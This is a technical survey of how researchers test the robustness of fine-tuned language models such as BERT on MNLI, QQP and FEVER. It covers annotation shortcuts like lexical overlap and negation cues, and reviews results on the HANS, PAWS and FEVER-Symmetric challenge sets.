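# Measuring the out-of-distribution robustness of language models with MNLI, QQP and FEVER

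## The three tasks and the usual way of testing robustness

A pre-trained language model is a neural network that has first learned to predict words from a large amount of text. Researchers then adapt it to a particular task, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of that task. Most of this literature starts from BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its smaller version has 110 million parameters, very few by present standards. A fine-tuned model is robust if it still answers correctly when the test examples differ from those it was fine-tuned on.

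MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the pair "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", where the first does imply the second. A BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI might get this right by working out who paid whom, or by checking that every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. If the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the words still match, so the second method gives the same answer, which is now wrong. Both methods would score equally well on a test set that contained only pairs of the first kind.

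In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source and procedure as the training data. For this model, the ID test data are the MNLI development set, which was held out of training. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source or procedure, and the term is not very informative unless the difference is specified. A shortcut is a surface feature, such as word matching in this example, that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid basis for the answer. A challenge set is an OOD test set built so that a particular shortcut gives wrong answers.

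### MNLI, QQP and FEVER

In all three tasks, the model assigns a label to a pair of texts. *A Win-win Deal* (Liu, Meng et al., 2022) lists the training set sizes of the commonly used versions as 392,702 pairs for MNLI, 363,849 for QQP and 242,911 for FEVER.

MNLI stands for Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took sentences from ten genres of American English, including telephone transcripts, travel guides, government reports and fiction. A crowd worker read each sentence (the premise) and wrote three new ones (the hypotheses): one definitely correct given the premise (entailment), one possibly correct (neutral) and one definitely incorrect (contradiction). For the development and test sets, four more workers labelled each pair, and the majority decided the label. For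 example, the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" are labelled neutral, although one of the four workers chose entailment. Only five of the ten genres supply training pairs. The "matched" development and test sets come from those five, and the "mismatched" sets come from the other five.

QQP, or Quora Question Pairs, grew out of a practical problem at the question-and-answer site Quora, which wants a single page for each distinct question. Each pair of questions is labelled duplicate or non-duplicate. In the company's release note, reproduced in Baselight's *First Quora Dataset Release*, "What is the most populous state in the USA?" is a duplicate of "Which state in the United States has the most people?". Quora's first sampling method returned far too many duplicates, so the company added negative examples, some of them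 from pairs of "related questions" on the same topic. The Hugging Face copy has a pair that looks like one of these, in which the first question asks how Jerry Garcia died and the second asks what he was like as a person. Quora also warned that the pairs do not represent what people ask on the site.

Papers usually take their QQP training and development pairs from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark of nine English tasks that also includes MNLI. Some papers split QQP differently. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019), for example, uses a split from 2017, so two QQP development scores may come from different question pairs.

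FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) is a set of 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, built it in two stages. First, annotators read a sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote claims from it, each about a single fact. They then altered the claims by paraphrasing them, negating them, substituting a similar or a dissimilar entity or relation, or making them more general or more specific. In the second stage, annotators who knew which page each claim came from, but not which sentence, labelled it as supported, refuted or "not enough info", and recorded the evidence for the first two labels. For example, the claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" is labelled refuted, with the evidence "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons". Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa,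 was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The full FEVER task has three parts: finding the relevant documents, selecting the relevant sentences, and verifying the claim (*A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification*, 2020). Robustness studies of the kind described here use only the last part and give the model a claim with its evidence. "Not enough info" claims have no evidence by definition, so researchers have to supply a sentence to go with them. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) draw random sentences from the Wikipedia page closest to the claim.

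The figure of 242,911 training pairs comes from a version of FEVER that Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) processed and released in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*. The original training split has 145,449 claims. By the class shares that Liu and colleagues report, about 100,600 pairs in the processed version have the label "not enough info", compared with 35,639 claims in the original. The processing evidently repeats many claims with different sentences. The evaluation part of this version has 16,664 pairs, none of which have the label "not enough info".

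### How shortcuts get into the data

Crowd workers who must write three hypotheses for every premise find shortcuts, and these leave patterns in the data. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) describes several. Negation is an easy way to make a sentence false, so "no", "never" and "nothing" are more common in contradictions. To write a sentence that is merely possible, workers add a reason or a detail, so "because" is a sign of the neutral label. Entailed hypotheses tend to be vaguer than their premises, with words such as "some" and "various". Even the most predictive of these words appear in fairly few hypotheses, but there are many such words.

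To find out how much such words reveal about the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple text classifier, on the hypotheses alone. Whether a hypothesis follows depends on the premise, so a classifier that never sees the premise should do no better than always choosing the most frequent label. Always choosing that label scores 35.4% on the matched set and 35.2% on the mismatched set, while the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3%. This test is called a hypothesis-only baseline, and it takes little enough computation to run on any new dataset of sentence pairs.

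The same classifier also divides the evaluation data into an easy part, the pairs it labels correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a hard part, the remainder. DIIN, the strongest of three networks that Gururangan and colleagues retrained, scored 77.0% on the whole matched set, 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part. Gururangan and colleagues describe splitting the test sets, but *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) describes and uses the division as a split of the MNLI development set. Pre-training did not close the gap. A BERT model from which Du and colleagues had removed 40% of the weights still scored 91.0% on the easy pairs and 74.9% on the hard ones.

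Keeping only the hard pairs can introduce new artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a cue for the other two labels. Some easy pairs are also good examples of inference, such as inferring that a dog is an animal, even if the word "animal" also makes the label easy to guess. The gap between the two parts is best read as a sign that cues in the hypothesis help the model. It does not measure exactly how much they help, since the hard pairs may be harder for other reasons too.

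FEVER has the same weakness on the side of the claim. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on claims without any evidence and reached 61.7%, where always giving one label yields 33.3%. They ranked two-word phrases w by how strongly they go with a label l, using local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

The first factor is larger for phrases that often occur with the label, and the second is larger for phrases that make the label more likely than it is in general. The top phrase for refuted claims is "did not", as in the Magic Johnson example. Of the training claims that contain it, 83% are labelled refuted, although only about a fifth of the original training claims are. "Failed to" and "yet to" follow the same pattern. These phrases come from the alteration stage. Most annotators in the trials found it hard to negate a claim without adding "not", and Thorne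 and colleagues redesigned the interface to discourage this, with limited success.

BERT's claim-only score could also come from knowledge of the world, since BERT was trained on Wikipedia and might label a claim about a famous actor correctly without seeing the evidence. To check this, Schuster and colleagues trained an older network, InferSent, once with word vectors learned from large amounts of text and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the learned vectors and 54.1% with the random ones. Most of the advantage over 33.3% therefore remains when the network starts with no knowledge of words, so phrasing is the likelier source.

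A model can guess a FEVER label from the claim alone, which is called claim-only bias. The bias is large, since Schuster and colleagues found that BERT without evidence scored just 8% below NSMN, which reads the evidence and was the leading system in the FEVER shared task (a public competition on the dataset).

The remaining shortcut is lexical overlap, the share of words that the two texts have in common. It arises naturally in MNLI because deleting or rearranging words of the premise is a quick way to write a hypothesis that follows from it. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs in which all the words of the hypothesis come from the premise. They found 2,158 labelled entailment and 261 labelled something else, so predicting entailment for every such pair would be right 89% of the time. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis,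 and a model could handle these with a second crude rule. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) count 727 exceptions in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, presumably because they match words differently. Both counts are below 0.2% of the training set.

QQP has the same bias for a different reason. Its negative examples are largely related questions, which seldom consist of the same words. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found only about 1,000 pairs with identical words in different order, and 80% of these are paraphrases. A typical pair is "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?" A model trained without pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" gets little training signal that word order matters.

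All these figures describe the data. They show that a shortcut is available, but a model that sees both texts may not use it. Finding out whether it does requires test pairs on which the shortcut fails.

### The standard recipe

Most studies in this literature go through the same four steps.

1. Fine-tune the pre-trained model on the training set of one task, for example MNLI.
2. Score the fine-tuned model on the ID development set of that task.
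3. Score the same model, with no further training, on the matching challenge set.
4. Report the two accuracies side by side.

The second step uses the development set because GLUE keeps its test labels private and its server, as Liu and colleagues note, accepts only two submissions a day. The challenge set used in the third step must play no part in the earlier steps. If a researcher trains on some of its pairs, or picks the best version of the model by its challenge score, the result no longer measures out-of-distribution robustness.

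| Training set | ID development set | Usual challenge set | Shortcut tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9,815 matched pairs | HANS, 30,000 pairs | High lexical overlap means entailment |
| QQP | 40,432 pairs | PAWS-QQP, 677 pairs | Same words mean duplicate |
| FEVER | 16,664 pairs | FEVER-Symmetric, 717 pairs (version 1) and 712 (version 2) | The claim alone gives the label |

HANS consists of sentences from templates, PAWS of sentences with their words rearranged, and FEVER-Symmetric of claims that each appear with both supporting and refuting evidence. Each score measures robustness only to the shortcut listed in the last column of the table. HANS, for instance, doesn't test whether a model relies on the negation words that Gururangan and colleagues found in MNLI hypotheses. A model that stopped relying on overlap but still treated "never" as a sign of contradiction might well get a better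 HANS score. The easy and hard parts of MNLI are a better test of reliance on negation words.

### Challenge sets and natural shifts

Some OOD test sets, unlike challenge sets, test a natural shift, which is a change of source, genre or topic that nobody designed to defeat a shortcut. MNLI includes such a test set, called the mismatched set. The training data covers five genres, including telephone calls and travel guides, while the mismatched set covers others, including fundraising letters and the report of the 9/11 Commission. This change of genre lowers accuracy very little. ESIM, a strong network from before BERT, scored 72.3% on the matched test set and 72.1% on the mismatched one when Williams and colleagues trained it on MNLI.

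The premises of the mismatched set are new, but crowd workers wrote its hypotheses under the same kind of instructions, so the artefacts remain. The fastText classifier, which reads only hypotheses, lost less than two points between the two sets. ESIM's scores therefore don't show that it had learned to reason about sentences in any genre. A natural shift can leave a shortcut fully intact, and a model that relies heavily on that shortcut can still score well. A challenge set made of template sentences about judges and actors, in turn, reveals little about how a model handles a new genre such as fundraising letters.

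Some test sets remove a shortcut and change the type of text at the same time. PAWS, for example, also has a version with 8,000 test pairs from Wikipedia, which researchers often use to test models trained on QQP. The overlap shortcut fails on these pairs, but they are also encyclopaedia sentences, whereas the training data were questions. Either change could therefore cause a drop in accuracy.

### Why these three tasks

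Du and colleagues call MNLI, FEVER and QQP the three most widely used datasets for studying shortcuts and OOD generalisation in pre-trained models. They are popular largely because they are convenient. Each has hundreds of thousands of training pairs, and each involves classifying a pair of texts, so the same program works for all three with small changes. MNLI and QQP were already standard through GLUE, and earlier work had found that models which do well on MNLI tend to do well on GLUE as a whole, which made MNLI seem a fair proxy for general language understanding. Then, between February and August 2019, the papers on HANS, PAWS and FEVER-Symmetric gave each task a public challenge set aimed at a documented flaw in its training data. Anyone with a new training method could test it on all three tasks and compare the results with published ones. However, HANS and PAWS both target lexical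 overlap, so the three challenge sets cover only two kinds of shortcut.

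## What HANS shows about inference models

HANS, the usual challenge set for MNLI, is short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI (natural language inference) Systems. In every HANS pair, all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in exactly half of the pairs, so a model that only matched words would answer "entailment" every time and score 50%.

### Three heuristics

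McCoy and colleagues distinguish three heuristics that such a model might follow. The lexical overlap heuristic is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words, in any order. The subsequence heuristic is to assume that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. The constituent heuristic is to assume that a premise entails any complete unit of its grammatical structure, such as a clause. Every constituent is an unbroken run of words, so the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic.

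| Heuristic | Pair where it works | Pair where it fails | MNLI training pairs that support it | MNLI training pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" / "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The judge called the lawyer" / "The lawyer called the judge" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" / "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
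| Constituent | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" / "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

Because the heuristics are nested, the 2,158 pairs include the 1,274, which include the 1,004. The subsequence and constituent heuristics are each right for about 95% of the training pairs they apply to, compared with 89% for lexical overlap. Without the subsequence pairs, 884 pairs support the overlap heuristic and 189 contradict it, so it is right only 82% of the time when the hypothesis rearranges or skips words. MNLI contains some good counterexamples. For instance, "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". But McCoy and colleagues expected such counterexamples to be too rare to stop a model from learning the heuristics.

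### Templates and controls

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates (sentence patterns with open slots) where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One template has the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" and the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each of the 30 templates supplies 1,000 pairs, for 10,000 per heuristic. Lexical overlap hypotheses are never unbroken runs of words from the premise, and subsequence hypotheses are never constituents of it, so each part of the dataset tests something that the narrower parts do not.

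HANS has two controls that guard against easier explanations for a right or wrong answer. First, McCoy and colleagues started from a vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject of every verb and a plausible object of every transitive verb, and checked their additions by hand. Otherwise, a model could reject an absurd sentence such as "The book read the student" without using the premise. Second, the templates use only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each relevant construction. To recognize that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", for example, a model must have learned that "believed" can introduce a clause. A model is therefore unlikely to fail because it was never trained on the verb in that use, although the sentence as a whole may still be of an unfamiliar type.

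### The original results

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI: the Decomposable Attention model (DA), which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads the words in sequence; SPINN, which combines phrases according to a parse tree; and BERT. HANS has only two labels, so an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, entailment (range over the three heuristics) | HANS, non-entailment: overlap | HANS, non-entailment: subsequence | HANS, non-entailment: constituent |
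|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Random guessing would score about 50% in every HANS column, far better than any of these four models did on the non-entailment pairs. They answered "entailment" almost regardless of the sentence, as a model relying on the heuristics would.

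BERT's averages hide a wide spread between templates:

| Heuristic | BERT's accuracy on each non-entailment template |
|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Conjunctions 39%, prepositional phrases 25%, relative clauses 18%, passives 0%, subject-object swaps 0% |
| Subsequence | Between 0% and 10% on all five |
| Constituent | Clause after "if" or "unless" 50%, clause after a verb such as "said" 22%, adverbs such as "probably" 8%, clauses joined by "or" 1%, main clause of a conditional 0% |

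BERT correctly rejected 39% of the conjunction pairs, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". But it also wrongly rejected 23% of the pairs in the matching entailment template, so some of its success may only reflect a greater readiness to reject sentences with "and". The 50% on conditional clauses is better evidence of sensitivity to meaning, since BERT accepted nearly all the corresponding clauses after words such as "because". Yet from sentences such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it always concluded that the lawyer danced.

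These results come from one BERT model, and other training runs give different results. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) reports averages of 19% on subject-object swaps and 28% on all non-entailment overlap pairs, over 100 runs. A recent rerun in *UNMASK* (2026) gave 9.5% on the non-entailment overlap pairs. For the later models Llama and Qwen, most of the HANS gains from the training method in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) are still on the non-entailment pairs.

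### How people do on HANS

A model's low score on HANS would mean little if people also found the pairs hard. McCoy and colleagues tested workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, who averaged 76%, and three linguists unfamiliar with the project, who averaged 97%. Each worker judged 57 HANS pairs and ten very easy control pairs. The analysis excluded the 105 of 200 workers who got any control wrong, so the 76% covers only the 95 more careful workers.

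Workers from the same site had scored 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder for people too. But McCoy and colleagues argue that people's errors have a different cause from the models', because the workers scored 75% when the right answer was entailment and 77% when it was not. People who relied on the heuristics would have done much better on the entailment pairs, as the models did.

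The argument holds for the average, but people may still fall for particular templates. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" and then answered yes when asked whether Jerry had played the violin. The sentence resembles one of the subsequence templates, so at least for that template, a model's mistake may be one that people make too.

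### Training on similar pairs

If MNLI has too few counterexamples, adding some should help. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the same 30 templates to the MNLI training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. DA reached only 26% on the non-entailment overlap pairs, as expected, since it does not represent word order. So BERT can learn the distinctions in HANS, but it could have done so by memorising which template goes with which label.

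To test this, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each, they left six of the 30 templates out of the added data and tested the models on those six. The results for a construction are more informative when its entailment and non-entailment versions are shown together. The table compares BERT trained on MNLI alone with BERT also trained on the added data without the template being tested.

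| Construction withheld | Entailment pairs: MNLI alone → with added data | Non-entailment pairs: MNLI alone → with added data |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases (overlap) | 100% → 100% | 25% → 97% |
| Relative clauses (overlap) | 99% → 100% | 18% → 84% |
| Adverbs ("certainly", "probably") | 100% → 96% | 8% → 84% |
| Clause after a verb ("remembered", "said") | 99% → 43% | 22% → 98% |
| Clause after "because", "unless" etc. | 100% → 3% | 50% → 100% |
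| Passives | 100% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The first three rows show successful transfer. BERT learned to distinguish "certainly" from "probably", for example, although neither adverb template was in the added data. The 100% for clauses after "unless" is a failure, however, because the model had switched from accepting nearly every clause to rejecting nearly every clause, including those after "because", which it should have accepted.

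McCoy and colleagues ran two experiments on passives, one in which all the passives in the added data were labelled entailment and one in which they were all labelled non-entailment. In both, BERT gave that same label to all the withheld passives, for which the opposite label was correct. It apparently learnt a label for the passive construction without working out who did what to whom.

The added data also helped on another set of overlap pairs, built around comparisons such as one animal being nastier than another. Accuracy on the non-entailment pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect the gains differed because most HANS sentences are short.

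Min and colleagues used augmentation to test two explanations for why BERT fails on HANS. Either pre-training did not give it the necessary knowledge of syntax, or it has that knowledge but fine-tuning on MNLI does not teach it to use it. If the second explanation is right, training on a few examples of one construction should also improve accuracy on others. Min and colleagues took up to 1,215 sentences from MNLI, swapped subject and object, and added each original with its swapped version as a non-entailment pair. Accuracy on the HANS swaps rose from 19% to 100%. It also rose from 33% to 83% on relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on prepositional phrases, although none of the added examples were designed to teach these constructions. However, accuracy only rose from 1% to 13% on passives and from 13% to 18% on the non-entailment pairs for the constituent heuristic. BERT thus seems to have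 had unused knowledge of some constructions, but for others it either lacked the knowledge or could not access it. Augmentation also reduced accuracy on the overlap pairs labelled entailment from 96% to 77%.

### Does a low score mean that the model uses the heuristic?

A model that follows the heuristics must fail on the non-entailment half of HANS, but a model might also fail on these pairs for another reason. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) looked for such a reason in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* by comparing HANS with pairs from the MNLI development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. They used BERT and the large version of RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pre-trained on about ten times as much text.

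| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | High-overlap MNLI, entailment | High-overlap MNLI, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

If high overlap were enough to make RoBERTa answer "entailment", it should also have failed on the MNLI pairs. Joshi and colleagues point out that the HANS pairs also require understanding passives, adverbs such as "probably" and other constructions that are rare in MNLI, which may explain part of the drop. On this view, HANS shows a real weakness, but the model depends on overlap less than its HANS score suggests.

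But the two sets also differ in overlap. HANS pairs have full overlap, while the MNLI pairs only need more than 80%, so most of them could contain a new word that makes the label easy to identify. If the premise is about two men in wheelchairs and the hypothesis about two women, the word "women" is enough to recognise the contradiction. The comparison must include very few pairs without a new word. Based on the two counts of such non-entailment pairs in the MNLI training set, 261 and 727, the development set would have between 7 and 18. The 93.6% is therefore almost no evidence of how RoBERTa handles human-written pairs with full overlap.

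### Relevant and irrelevant features

Joshi and colleagues also question whether a model should ignore overlap at all. The director's name is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive, so replacing it shouldn't change the model's prediction. But the word "not" in an MNLI hypothesis affects the meaning. A model shouldn't predict contradiction whenever it sees "not", but it must take the word into account to tell whether "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise.

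They express the difference with two probabilities, for a feature x and a label y:

PN(x, y) = p( the label changes when x is replaced | x is present and the label is y )

PS(x, y) = p( the label becomes y when x is added | x is absent and the label is not y )

PN is the probability of necessity and PS the probability of sufficiency, both averaged over the contexts in which the feature might occur. Both are low for an irrelevant feature. Overlap has a high PN, because replacing a shared word in an entailed hypothesis usually breaks the entailment. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The teacher paid the doctor". Its PS is low, as the HANS pairs show. Joshi and colleagues relabelled a sample of only 20 examples and estimated PN at 0.7 for overlap, 0.8 for negation and 0 for a pair of exclamation marks they had added to MNLI hypotheses as an artificial shortcut.

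To test whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature, a researcher can change the feature and check that the prediction stays the same. This doesn't work for overlap, because changing it often changes the correct label too. HANS instead keeps the overlap fixed and varies the label, but this requires changing something else in the sentence, which the model must also interpret correctly. A HANS score therefore always depends on both the model's reliance on overlap and its ability to interpret the other change.

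Two further experiments by Joshi and colleagues support this. In the first, they trained RoBERTa on high-overlap pairs with equal numbers of each label, so that overlap could not predict the label, and the model still did badly on low-overlap pairs. They found no large difference when they repeated the experiment with the exclamation marks. In the second, they removed the information about each feature from a model's internal representation of the sentences. Removing the overlap information sharply reduced accuracy on the task, while removing the exclamation mark information barely reduced it.

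*Competency Problems* (2021) sets a stricter standard by assuming that no single feature should carry any information about the label in a language-understanding task. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) applies this standard explicitly to overlap. The standard makes sense for building test sets, and the equal halves of HANS satisfy it, but it is less convincing as a description of language. A hypothesis without new words can't introduce a new person, place or object, which rules out many of the ways a sentence can fail to follow. Overlap is therefore some evidence of entailment, and the harm comes from treating it as sufficient. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that nearly every feature has some correlation with the label, so researchers need knowledge of the subject to identify the harmful correlations.

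### The case for the original reading

The best reply to the objection about unfamiliar constructions comes from tests on sentences that people wrote. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on SNLI, an older dataset that crowd workers produced in the same way, with the SNLI pairs sorted by word overlap. One pair with full overlap, written in ordinary grammar, has a premise in which a young lady hugs an old man and the hypothesis "The young man is giving the old man a hug".

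| Test pairs, non-entailment only | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, full overlap | 13.3% | 17.6% |
| SNLI, overlap from 80% to just under 100% | 83.0% | 92.7% |
| HANS | 29.3% | 48.2% |

The second row closely matches the MNLI figures of Joshi and colleagues, which suggests that the absence of a new word accounts for most of the difference. Both models did worse on the human-written pairs with full overlap than on HANS, so the artificial templates can't be the main cause of the failure. Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI has wrong labels, especially in small groups like this one. But if BERT's real accuracy here were 83%, more than four fifths of the labels would have to be wrong to produce a score of 13.3%.

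The training data support the same conclusion. When Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs from MNLI, starting with those with the highest word overlap, the HANS accuracy of most pre-trained models fell to about chance, but removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. Most of the HANS constructions were presumably about equally unfamiliar to the models in both cases. Rajaee and colleagues also tested BERT before any fine-tuning, by having it fill in "yes", "maybe" or "no" between the two sentences. It correctly labelled 57.5% of the HANS entailment pairs and 53.1% of the others. After fine-tuning on 128 examples, the figures were 99.9% and 0.1%. BERT did little better than guessing before fine-tuning, but its strong preference for entailment clearly came from the fine-tuning.

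Individual predictions also provide some evidence. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) estimated which training examples most affected BERT's answer to a given test pair. For 30 HANS pairs, these examples tended to have high overlap, and the tendency was just as strong when BERT answered non-entailment. It was about five times weaker for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs. Han and colleagues call such a pattern necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model exploits a shortcut.

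Overlap matters even for non-entailment answers, which fits the view that it is partial evidence. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024), a later study of BERT's components, supports this view more directly. It examined the attention heads of a BERT model that got 86.7% of the subject-object swaps right. Attention heads are small components that determine which other words the model draws on when it processes a word. Nine heads appeared in every reduced version of the network that the study extracted, including versions that failed HANS almost completely, and four of the nine mainly link words that occur in both sentences. Removing three of the nine lowered accuracy on the swaps to 3.6%, while MNLI accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. If these heads only implemented the shortcut, removing them should have improved the HANS score. The model evidently gets the swaps right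 by building on simple features such as repeated words, so a good HANS score does not mean that a model ignores overlap.

HANS tests only pairs with high word overlap, so a model could score 100% on it and still be biased on pairs with low overlap. Rajaee and colleagues found that BERT has the opposite bias to the one HANS tests for. When the hypothesis shares few words with the premise, BERT tends to predict non-entailment, even if the hypothesis follows. On SNLI pairs with some overlap but less than 20%, it got 96.7% of the non-entailment pairs right and only 55.5% of the entailment pairs.

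## What PAWS and FEVER-Symmetric show

Unlike HANS, the usual challenge sets for QQP and FEVER start from sentences in existing text. PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) pairs sentences that share nearly all their words but usually differ in word order.

### Making a PAWS pair

Zhang and colleagues built PAWS in two parts, PAWS-QQP from QQP sentences and PAWS-Wiki from Wikipedia sentences. The main procedure has four steps.

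1. **Tagging.** A program labels each word with its part of speech, and labels names of people, places and organisations when it is more than 95% certain. "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes noun, preposition, location, preposition, location.
2. **Swapping.** A second program fills these slots again from left to right. It uses every word or name of the original once and puts it only in a slot with the same tag. New York and Florida can change places, but neither can replace "flights". A language model scores the unfinished sentences, and the program keeps the 100 best at each slot, a method called beam search.
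3. **Correction.** Annotators read each new sentence without its source, and accept, repair or reject it. Of 16,280 new questions made from QQP, they accepted 10,699, repaired 3,626 and rejected 1,955.
4. **Judgement.** Five people decide whether the original and the new sentence are paraphrases.

The second step ends with a check on fluency. If s is the original and s′ is the best sentence that differs from it, the pair goes forward only if

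LM(s′) ≥ LM(s) − 3

where LM is the logarithm of the probability that the language model gives the sentence. With natural logarithms, the new sentence may be up to about 20 times less probable than the original. Only about 3% of the source sentences had a swap that passed. Zhang and colleagues also removed 99% of the swaps that merely reordered a list, such as "A and B" becoming "B and A".

The PAWS experiments used only pairs on which at least four of the five judges agreed. One excluded pair consisted of the question of why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries swapped. Three judges said the meaning differed and two said it did not. The rule reduced the QQP part from 14,325 pairs to 12,665, so PAWS contains few borderline cases.

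### Why only the Wikipedia part uses back translation

Swapping words usually changes the meaning. The judges found that 67% of the swapped QQP pairs and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs were not paraphrases. To obtain more paraphrases, Zhang and colleagues translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back into English, keeping the five best translations in each direction. They selected results with nearly the same words as the original, and ensured that at least half differed in word order. Back-translation turned "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" into "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia", and in another pair it replaced "formed" with "founded". The judges accepted 94.9% of the 26,897 back-translated pairs as paraphrases.

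PAWS did not do the same for QQP because its swapped pairs were less one-sided to begin with, and because the translation systems, trained on other kinds of text, handled Quora questions badly. As a result, the two parts differ in more than topic. In PAWS-QQP, every pair comes from a swap, so the two questions have the same words apart from repairs, and the paraphrases (31.3% of the pairs) are cases where the swap happened to preserve the meaning. In PAWS-Wiki, 44.2% of the pairs are paraphrases, and many pairs also have a word or two replaced.

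Back translation could easily have created a new shortcut, because a replaced word would be a sign of a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by combining the two methods. If swapping changes a sentence's meaning and back translation preserves it, the two new sentences form a non-paraphrase pair that can have both reordered and replaced words. This seems to have worked against the simplest form of the shortcut. A bag-of-words model, which compares single words and two-word phrases without wider context, scored only 55.8% on PAWS-Wiki after training on it, about the same as always answering "not a paraphrase".

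Zhang and colleagues deliberately left another artefact in the training data. Annotators sometimes repaired a swapped sentence by restoring the original, which produced a pair of identical sentences. Zhang and colleagues deleted these pairs from the development and test sets but kept them for training, where they make up about 8% of the data. Without them, a trained model would give identical sentences a low similarity score. Training on PAWS alone can evidently make a model switch from assuming that high overlap means a paraphrase to assuming that it means the sentences differ in meaning.

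### Missing examples or missing ability

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on QQP, and then again on QQP plus the 11,988 training pairs of PAWS-QQP. DA is the Decomposable Attention model from the HANS experiments, and BiLSTM is a network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Trained on QQP, tested on QQP | Trained on QQP, tested on PAWS-QQP | Trained on both, tested on PAWS-QQP |
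|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| DA | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

Every model trained only on QQP scored close to 31%, roughly the accuracy of calling every pair a paraphrase. BERT, for example, labelled "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" as duplicates. After training with the added pairs, BERT no longer labelled these two questions as duplicates, and its accuracy on QQP stayed at 90.5%.

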